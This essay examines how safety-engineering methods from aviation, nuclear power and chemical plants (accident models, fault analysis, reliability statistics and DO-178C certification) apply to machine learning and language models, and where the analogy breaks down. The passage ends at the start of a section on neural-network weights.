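# Applying safety engineering from aviation and other high-risk industries to machine learning, and where the analogy fails

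## Accidents, hazards and the methods safety engineers use

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering concerned with foreseeing accidents, designing systems to prevent them, and investigating those that still happen. Most of its formal methods date from the decades after the Second World War. According to NASA's *introduction to system safety* (2013), several industries developed them in parallel under different pressures. American nuclear authorities faced a public debate about reactors, airlines had to persuade a wary public to fly, chemical companies were running bigger plants with more deadly substances, and the Department of Defense was building ballistic missiles.

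Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. It now helps to diagnose patients, approve loans and drive cars. Since 2016, researchers have proposed that machine learning developers adopt the safety methods of older industries such as aviation. Engineers devised those methods for particular kinds of system, so the proposal's success depends on how closely machine learning resembles those systems.

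### Reliable is not the same as safe

A loss is an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable, such as a death, an injury or a wrongful denial of care. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss in unfavourable conditions. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear power station. A release of radioactive material is a hazard, but whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. Engineers focus on the hazard because they can influence the release but not the wind.

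A failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires. Reliability is the probability that something performs its specified function for a given time. Safety is the absence of losses, but since no system is free of risk, engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, calls a system safe when its risk (how often harm occurs, combined with how bad it is) falls below the level society tolerates.

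Reliability and safety are different properties, though people easily confuse them. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson, who has worked on software accidents for about forty years, uses a gun to illustrate the difference. If someone fires a gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, the gun is reliable and safe. If they fire it in a crowded shopping mall, it is just as reliable but not safe. Her example can be extended to a gun that jams in the mall, which is unreliable but hurts nobody.

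Accidents can happen in real systems even when no component fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, and according to the explanation in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), nothing in it had failed. Sensors in the landing legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew to expect. The software, as its requirements specified, treated these signals as proof of touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

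### Three ways to explain an accident

What engineers look for depends on their theory of accidents. Three theories matter here, and one disaster shows how they differ. In December 1984, a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that heats up violently on contact with water. By conservative estimates, the release killed 2,000 people and injured 200,000.

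The oldest theory treats an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Its first well-known version, from the 1930s, was Herbert Heinrich's row of falling dominoes, in which removing one keeps the later ones standing. In a rough version of the chain at Bhopal, a worker washed out some pipes without a safety disk in place to back up the valves, water leaked into a tank, the tank's contents exploded, a relief valve opened, gas escaped, and the wind carried it into town. The theory is appealing largely because every link suggests a remedy.

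It is hard to decide where the chain begins. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. But the maintenance department was responsible for inserting the disk, the maintenance sheet did not mention it, and management had cut the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. Any of these could be called the "root cause", and nothing in the chain itself favors one over the others.

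James Reason's Swiss cheese model, from 1990, shifts attention from the individual worker to the wider system. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes by front-line workers. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, arise away from the front line, from poor training, thin staffing or bad equipment design. The safeguards at Bhopal included a refrigeration unit, a temperature alarm, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas, a flare tower to burn it off and a water curtain to knock it down.

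If five barriers each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. Joint failure is more likely when one shared cause can make several barriers fail, which safety engineers call common-cause failure. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives an example from radiotherapy: a clinic adds a second physicist to check each treatment plan, but the clinic is so busy that both physicists rush and miss the same item. According to *swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality, barriers in hospitals fail together more often than independence would predict.

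The holes in Bhopal's defences lined up for reasons that had little to do with chance. Management had switched off the refrigeration to save money, then raised the alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C to suit the warmer tank. The scrubber could handle only small leaks. The water curtain reached at most 50 feet, but the gas left its stack at 108 feet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. That is a fair criticism of people who multiply the probabilities as if the failures were independent, but it is less fair to Reason, because the latent conditions he describes can open holes in several slices at once.

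Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem instead of modelling accidents as chains of events. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a program. To keep a process safe, it needs a goal, a way to act on the process, feedback about the process's current state, and a reasonably accurate model of how the process works. Accidents happen when controllers do not enforce safety constraints, often because their model no longer matches the real process.

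One constraint at Bhopal was that the chemical had to stay cold, but once the plant stopped logging tank temperatures, nobody would have seen them rise. A company audit two years before the disaster had listed leaking valves and pipe-cleaning without safety disks, but nobody checked that the plant had corrected these problems. On this account, the worker with the hose matters rather little, because some other mistake would eventually have caused the same damage.

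STAMP covers more than the other two theories, but if causes can lie anywhere from a valve to a legislature, an investigator again has to decide where to stop. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons made so far, the analysis method built on STAMP found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus many others, and for less money. They are promoting the method, and they point readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. Wong and Pawlicki are less enthusiastic. They think techniques based on event chains can work well, and they recommend tracing causes up to organisations and society where resources allow.

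Four methods put these theories to use:

- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each function can fail and score each failure for priority.
- With a fault tree, they start from one unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a chemical process part by part and asks what would follow if conditions departed from the design.
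- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method built on STAMP, analysts map who controls what and ask when each control action would be unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas say the first three methods come from thinking of accidents as chains of events. In her book, Leveson also calls FMEA unsuitable for safety analysis because it looks for component failures, and the Mars lander crashed without one.

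### What changes with software, and again with learned software

Pumps wear out, so engineers can run a thousand of them until they break, calculate a failure rate, and install a second pump in case the first one stops. Software has no comparable failure rate to measure. Leveson describes a program as the design of a machine without the physical machine. It does not corrode or wear out, and every copy is identical, so a backup computer running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input at the same moment.

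Software fails because of flaws in its design, especially in its requirements, which state what the program should do. Leveson cites an examination of 387 errors that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous ones came mostly from requirements that did not match what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. A program that is harmless in one system can also cause an accident in another. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software caused no trouble on that rocket, but it led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

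Testing is of limited help. Leveson reports an estimate of 10<sup>40</sup> possible states for TCAS, the system that warns airliners of an impending collision, far more than anyone could test. Even a complete test would only check the program against its requirements, and would not reveal that a requirement was missing. Software also lacks the physical constraints that limit how complicated a machine can become, so programmers can easily build something that no one fully understands. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to an international report on AI safety, describes generative AI as the extreme case of it.

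Machine learning also removes the written requirement. Instead of specifying what a pedestrian looks like, developers collect labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's answers on those pictures are mostly right. A failure is a departure from specification, and Leveson notes that where there are no requirements, stated or assumed, nothing can count as a failure. Anyone who wants to list the failures of a learned model must therefore first specify what it should do.

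The National Academies committee warns that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs unlike its training data, and that "unlike" is hard to define. A picture consists of so many numbers that every new picture is far from every old one, and current methods have difficulty telling whether the training examples cover a given case. Tiny changes, invisible to a person, led one well-known image classifier to label a photograph of a school bus an ostrich. Engineers cannot easily find such gaps by inspecting the model, because its internal workings are hard to interpret.

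The committee also notes that a 5 per cent error rate on a standard image-recognition test counts as excellent, while established techniques for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because a mislabelled picture and a failed subsystem are different units, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. The committee concludes that designers will have to build systems that stay safe even though their perception is often wrong.

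### Who proposed the transfer

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made an early and unusually exact case. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defined safety as the minimisation of two things: the risk of serious harm, where the probabilities are known, and the uncertainty about harm, where they are not. He then asked how much of this ordinary training achieves. Training picks the function $h$ with the smallest average error over $m$ examples,

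$$R^{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the right answer and $L$ a score for how far the prediction misses. (Machine-learning researchers call $L$ a "loss function", which has nothing to do with loss in the safety engineer's sense. Varshney's point is partly that it should.) With enough examples this average approaches the error to expect in use, provided that the examples resemble the cases the system will meet.

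They may not. Rare cases may have no training examples, so the model's predictions for them reflect only the assumptions built into the algorithm. Good average performance also gives little assurance to a doctor who will use the model on a handful of patients. $L$ measures how wrong a prediction is, regardless of whether the error harms anyone.

Varshney's remedies came from four strategies that engineers already used:

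| Strategy | In engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship with no hydrogen in it | Models simple enough for people to inspect |
| Safety reserves | A structure stronger than its expected load | Training against the worst case instead of the average |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse | A model that declines to answer and hands the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits and posted warnings | Interfaces that guide users, and code and data open to public audit |

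He saw a problem with the third method. Models usually decline to make a prediction when their confidence is low, but the confidence score means very little where there were no training examples, so a model may fail to decline in the cases where it most needs to. He advised sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person. Later that year, he and a co-author extended the argument to robots, decision-making and data products in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016).

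Varshney applied these ideas only to consequential uses such as diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing. He classed choosing which news story to show first as harmless, which is harder to defend now.

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, drew on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that had avoided accidents. Their staff studied near misses (events that could have caused a loss but did not), distrusted easy explanations, and let anyone halt operations. Dietterich argued that people and AI together must work in the same way, and that nobody should deploy AI where they cannot do so.

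Dietterich's example was face recognition. Over 15 deployments, police in South Wales found 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten were wrong. Officers with time to check each alarm could perhaps manage that error rate, but an officer using the same software in a body camera could not manage it while facing a suspect who may be armed. Leveson criticises the school of thought behind his proposal for assuming that reliable organisations are safe, but the disagreement is partly about the word "reliable", since the habits Dietterich lists are mostly ways of looking for hazards.

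In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on aerospace and medicine to propose a procedure for companies to audit their own AI. It included FMEA, which, as far as they knew, nobody had yet applied to the ethical risks of AI products in large-scale use. Dobbe, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), took the other side of Leveson's divide and worked through seven of her lessons, starting with the one about reliability. The same year, in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at about six technology companies about both FMEA and STPA. The practitioners thought the methods could give their work a structure it lacked, but doubted that they would fit the pace of the industry. Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues had been less hopeful after eight earlier interviews, concluding that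 existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Because both studies collected opinions, neither could show whether the methods prevent harm.

Varshney and Dietterich wrote largely about errors with grave consequences, while the later writers were concerned with algorithmic harm, meaning harm to people from automated or data-driven decisions and outputs, including unfair treatment and harm to a group's standing. Dobbe's first example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system that, by his account, discriminated by ethnicity and income. Families fell into debt and lost their homes. His second example is predictive policing, where a developer who checks only the model for bias will miss a feedback loop. Police make more arrests where they patrol more,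 developers train a model on the arrest records, police use its output to send patrols back to the same streets, and the new arrests become training data.

Harms like these are harder to agree on than a plane crash, which everybody counts as a loss. Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed computing research on harm in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) and found more consensus about some kinds than others. Researchers had studied unfair allocation of resources and demeaning portrayals of groups in some depth, but had probably left other harms under-described. STPA begins with a list of losses that the people with a stake in the system draw up, so an analysis can go wrong at its first step if some of those people are left out.

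### A new science, or one more complex system

Kroll and colleagues hold that AI needs no safety science of its own. They complain that writers on AI safety, including Nick Bostrom, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, often treat AI as an alien technology for which everything must start from scratch. In their view, disasters follow familiar conditions: constant rush, a culture in which nobody wants bad news, and incentives that reward growth over caution. A good benchmark score describes only a component, and the lander failed even though its components worked. These arguments are persuasive about organisations. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about harm from hypothetical future AI, which does not follow from safety science. Engineers routinely analyse hazards in systems that do not exist yet, and Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA while a design is still a concept.

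The better evidence that machine learning poses new safety problems comes from people who build safety-critical systems. The National Academies committee found that established software safeguards are generally incompatible with technology that has no specification, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. It called for the machine learning and safety engineering professions, which have little contact, to develop a more specialised approach together. This claim is much narrower than the one Kroll and colleagues attack, and it is compatible with most of what they say. Existing methods for checking components may not work on a learned model, even when the company deploying it fails in familiar ways.

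System safety, the tradition Kroll and colleagues appeal to, was itself once a new science. Dobbe traces it to the 1950s, when aviation and aerospace engineers found that their systems had become too complex for their existing safety methods.

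## Airliners: how aviation became safe

Flying on a scheduled airline is so safe that, by a 1998 estimate, a person who took a random flight every day would need about 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that the tests and calculations regulators use to approve a new airliner could never show it to be that safe. If he is right, airliners became safe mostly by other means, which an industry that copies only the tests and calculations will miss.

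### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators expect each critical system on an airliner to fail less than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The number 100 is a convention, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) describes as arbitrary.

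The requirement seems less excessive for a whole fleet than for a single part. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. A system that only just meets the requirement has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in that fleet during that time, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

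Directly observing the required performance would take a billion hours of testing, or more than 114,000 years, and even that would be weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a test without failures can show

Let $p$ be the chance that a system fails in one trial, which might be an hour of flight or a single query. If $p$ stays constant and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

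$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes $n$ trials without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95 of 100 tests of $n$ trials each.

Suppose a manufacturer runs ten copies of a flight-control unit day and night for a year, and none fails. After those 87,600 hours, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/87,600, or one failure in 29,200 hours. The requirement is one failure in a billion hours, which is about 34,000 times stricter. Meeting it at the same confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. Even a 114,000-year test would be too short, because a unit that fails three times as often as the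 rules allow would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing.

Suppose a developer asks a language model 10,000 questions about medicines, and graders find no dangerous answers. The bound is 3/10,000, or one dangerous answer in about 3,300. If the public then asks 10 million such questions a day, the test result is consistent with up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take 30 million test questions with no dangerous answers.

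A developer can get through thirty million questions faster by running many copies of a model at once, but nobody can speed up 342,000 years of flying. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA grant that testers could in theory establish extreme reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely and runs much faster in testing than in use. Flight-control software does not qualify because it receives ten or more inputs a second.

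For the language model, running enough trials is the easier part. The $3/n$ bound also requires that the test questions resemble the public's and that somebody notices every dangerous answer. A wrong dose can appear in a fluent, sensible-looking paragraph, and checking 30 million paragraphs would take either a great many pharmacists or another program that makes mistakes of its own. The same has happened in testing conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back over 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests affordable, so doubts about the test set-up and about whatever judges the answers had become more important.

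In their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure should put the chance of it surviving another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure, and the same odds for a billion hours require a billion hours without failure. Anyone who claims more after a short test must have had good reasons for confidence beforehand.

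### Multiplying instead of testing

Officially, those reasons come from redundancy. An airliner has more engines than it needs to stay in the air, and several hydraulic systems when one would be enough. If one part has a probability of 0.0001 of failing over a given time, two independent parts have a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001 of both failing. Engineers can test for one failure in ten thousand, and they calculate the smaller probability instead of testing for it.

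The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently, and common-cause failures break that assumption. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. They restarted only after the plane had glided out of the cloud. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as evidence of a faulty instrument.

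Butler and Finelli show that engineers cannot test for independence at these levels. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and a voting system overrules any one that disagrees with the other two. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. Their estimate would then be more than 300 times too optimistic. To catch the error, they would have to test the whole system for the very long time that multiplying the failure rates was supposed to save.

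There is evidence that the assumption of independent failures is false for software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places.

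Developers also cannot reach the required reliability by fixing each fault as it turns up. The faults that cause errors most often are found first, so the remaining ones cause errors less often and take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

Downer adds that more testing cannot remove one difficulty, which is that engineers have to judge whether a test resembles real use in every way that matters, and they can never list all of those ways. To check that an engine can survive swallowing a bird, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, because thawed ones have lost moisture. People still argue over the species, number and speed of the birds. Such doubts hardly matter for most products, but a claim of one failure in a billion hours leaves almost no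 room for error, so a small mistake about what the test represents can matter more than the test's result.

Aviation's software guidance sets no numerical target for software errors because its drafters did not trust any available method of measuring them. It prescribes good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini described this as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove that software achieved it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

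### Design stability and recursive practice

Yet airliners do meet the target. Airlines have flown thousands of near-identical jets almost around the clock for decades, and for most types the record agrees with what regulators predicted. Downer explains this by what regulators do in practice. They examine how earlier aircraft performed and satisfy themselves that the proposed changes will not make things worse. Then, much like an insurer pricing a policy, they assume that the new type will do about as well as the old ones.

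This works only if new aircraft closely resemble old ones, a condition Downer calls design stability. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost seventy years. New composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, in which computers relay the pilot's commands, were expected to save weight and fuel. Manufacturers nevertheless adopted them only after military aircraft had used both for decades.

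A stable design and a long record are enough to predict that the next airliner will be about as safe as the last. To make it safer, the industry also has to learn from its failures and refine the design. Downer calls this recursive practice, a term he borrows from the historian Edward Constant. For example, airliners have oval windows because two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after stress cracked the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests on the ground had missed this weakness.

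Learning from accidents can be slow and very specific. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and killed. The designers had foreseen a tear and divided the skin into ten-inch panels with reinforcing straps, so that a crack would open one flap and let the pressure out gently. But salt water had seeped between the metal sheets and corroded them, fatigue cracks had spread, and the straps did not contain the tear. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by an engineering belief that was reasonable and well supported but wrong. Downer expects more of these accidents in innovative designs, though they are also the ones that teach engineers the most.

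Each condition depends on the other. Investigators often learn a detail, such as how metal fatigues around a particular arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air. If the next aircraft has different rivets, much of that lesson no longer applies. Such combinations are also so rare that it takes a large fleet flying for many hours to reveal them.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde differed from the standard airframe in almost every respect, including its wing, alloys, landing gear, cruising height and a nose that tilted so that the pilots could see the runway. It entered service in 1976 and had one serious accident, the crash near Paris in July 2000, before it retired in 2003. Only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in all. Even if every flight had been safe, the $3/n$ bound on the crash rate would have been one in about 17,000 flights, so the decades without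 a crash before 2000 were very weak evidence of airliner-grade safety. Downer calculates that, with the crash included, Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

Downer's main target is nuclear reactors. Their regulators also test parts and multiply the results, but they have little operating experience to rely on. About 400 commercial reactors were running in 2011. Even if all of them had run without accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the required reliability. The reactors also differ in cooling, generation and how builders adapted them to each site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those accidents meant little for other plants because the designs were different. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, one plant's safe years can't be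 used as evidence that another plant is safe.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX updated an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s, but it changed the design more than that history suggests. The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward to keep them clear of the ground. It also added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Feature Not a Bug* (2025) describes MCAS as new to commercial aviation.

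In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, triggered the MCAS flight-control software, which forced the aircraft into a dive. The rest of the fleet kept flying until March 2019, when the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and regulators grounded the MAX for about twenty months. The two crashes killed 346 people. *Ship the Airplane* (2020), a Naked Capitalism blog post using figures from a site that tracks air crashes, puts the early MAX at 3.08 fatal crashes per million flights, against 0.23 for the rest of the 737 family. Two crashes are a small sample, but a thirteenfold difference is too large to attribute to bad luck alone.

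The MAX supports only part of Downer's theory. Decades of safe 737 flights were good evidence only about the parts of the aircraft that had not changed, which did not include MCAS. But the fault could have been found without a billion hours of flying. A single bad sensor was enough to start the dive. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that any single element can fail, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft should still be able to land safely.

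In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the two MAX crashes as avoidable. He sees them, along with the panel that blew out of another MAX in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing, as signs that Boeing was losing the habits that had made it safe. He also explains why rules could not fully replace those habits. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they cannot define a light modification precisely. Someone has to judge whether the old aircraft's record still applies, often with a great deal of money at stake.

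### The engineers' reply

Many engineers find this doubt excessive. Constant, whose term Downer borrowed, observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, argued that engineering aims to be useful and can tolerate gaps in strict knowledge. Downer accepts this for phones and even rockets, but not for claims of extreme reliability, because someone who says a meltdown is almost impossible is claiming to be almost certain and so cannot tolerate gaps in the evidence.

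A better objection to Downer is that design stability is easy to recognise afterwards but hard to measure beforehand. He treats composites and fly-by-wire as continuous with earlier designs, and Concorde as a break from them. Yet Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers considered composites a radical innovation. Downer's defence is that military aircraft had tried these technologies first. But he also says that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, so their record could not have shown that fly-by-wire would go a billion hours without a catastrophe. Unless the industry was lucky, it must have had some other justification for putting fly-by-wire into airliners.

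Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest what it was. For the most critical aviation software, developers must meet 71 separate objectives, most of them about checking requirements, designs and code. On this theory, the checks do not measure a failure rate. They give confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Call that confidence $c$, and let $q$ be the chance of failure per flight if there is a fault after all. Then

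$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ flights}) = c + (1-c)(1-q)^n.$$

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. If $c$ is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing, however long the fleet flies.

That leaves the 1 per cent. A thousand test flights are too few to cover the hundred million or more flights an aircraft type may make in its lifetime. But they may be enough to cover a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass safely, they count as evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They offered the theory as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers what values of $c$ they would accept.

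Their account fits well with Downer's, since both give a large role to experience in service. It also means that the first passengers on a new type take a larger risk than the official figure implies. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose nine in ten newly certified airliner types crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the tenth crashes once in a hundred. A passenger who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong. The estimated risk then falls as the type completes more flights without a crash.

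### Machine learning under the same conditions

Machine learning looks closer to airliners than to reactors in the amount of service experience it accumulates. A popular language model runs as identical copies, more alike than any two aircraft, and may handle more requests in a day than Concorde made flights in 27 years. At 10 million medical questions a day, a model would reach a billion in 100 days. If developers could recognise every dangerous answer, they could measure the model's failure rate in use far sooner than airlines can measure an aircraft's.

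Developers replace their leading models within months, and it is difficult to say how much of a model's record applies to its successor. Boeing can change an engine mounting without changing the tail, but retraining can alter every parameter in a model, including those behind answers that nobody wanted to change. Littlewood and Strigini already had this worry about ordinary software, where the parts at least stay separate. They argued that improving a system step by step is convincing only if engineers understand how each part affects the whole. They also knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are, such as an automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system. It is no easier to say whether a language model is similar to its predecessor.

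A developer's good record with a method gives only limited assurance that the next model it produces will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini also show that if a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and there is no other reason to trust it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight safe models in a row, this is 9/10, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the ninth is not safe enough.

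Some researchers have tried to count part of a system's safety record after its operating conditions change, instead of all or none of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider how much a self-driving car's safe winter driving shows about its safety in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, then calculate the least that the evidence supports under any prior beliefs consistent with their assumptions. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot show whether summer is more dangerous.

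In that example only the season changed, and weather and traffic records gave the researchers some reason for their 90 per cent. When a model is retrained, the system itself changes, and the main grounds for thinking it no worse are scores on the developer's own tests, whose relevance is in doubt. The discount should therefore be steeper. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an earlier analysis that also covers a change of software version, found that a very long clean record for the old version can make it harder to have confidence in the new one, because the new version may well not match such a good record.

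Recursive practice carries over only in part to machine learning. Developers do collect bad answers and train against them, and they can send a correction to every user at once, which no airline can do. But an aircraft engineer can specify a different window and know that it will stay in the design. A developer who trains away one bad answer has to test whether it is gone, whether it returns in other wording, and whether something else has broken, then test again after the next retraining. Investigators also need to know that a failure has happened. This is obvious after a crash, but someone who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice may never connect the error with the chatbot.

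The theory of Rushby and colleagues does not work for a language model either, because it needs a high value of $c$, the confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Nobody has that confidence in a language model, and without a full specification it is unclear what "no faults" would mean. With $c$ at zero, only $(1-q)^n$ is left, and it falls towards zero as the number of queries grows. Releasing a model to a few users first still limits the damage while developers learn what $q$ is, but it cannot support a claim that the model will never fail.

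To get around this problem, Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. This suits machine learning better than trying to match aviation's reliability figures. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s took this approach. They did not credit safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, whatever its makers claimed, so plants that needed more reliability had to get it from separate safeguards. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating a failure probability of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer with realistic test questions and a trustworthy way of grading the answers could run that many trials for every new model.

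## Neural networks in aircraft: what certification asks of learned software

Learned software could help a pilot find a runway in a camera image or steer a drone away from other traffic. A regulator has to approve such a system before it flies, and the usual approval process for airborne software assumes that people wrote the code to meet written requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry's standards bodies have spent several years working out what to ask for instead. So far, they would mostly admit models that stop learning before approval, keep them out of the most critical functions, and require developers to state the conditions in which each model should work.

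### How ordinary flight software gets approved

Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, guidance that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and that US and European regulators accept. Engineers first assess how a software malfunction could affect the aircraft, and the worst plausible effect determines the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
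|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every branch, and every condition within each branch |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

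Much of the work is tracing and testing. Developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them, and they record which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests run. If a branch never runs, the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

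Suppose a program deploys reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Two tests would cover both branches, one in which reverse thrust deploys and one in which it does not. Level A requires a third test because testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The three tests show that reverse thrust deploys when both conditions hold, stays off when only the wheel condition is false, and stays off when only the throttle condition is false. For $n$ conditions, this usually takes about $n+1$ tests, while trying every combination would take $2^n$.

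These checks give good reason to believe that a program does what its requirements specify and does little else. They cannot show that a requirement is wrong, as one was on the Mars Polar Lander.

### Weights instead of code

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by learned numbers called weights, $w$, adds a learned constant $b$, and in a common design passes on the result only if it is positive:

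$$y = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b).$$

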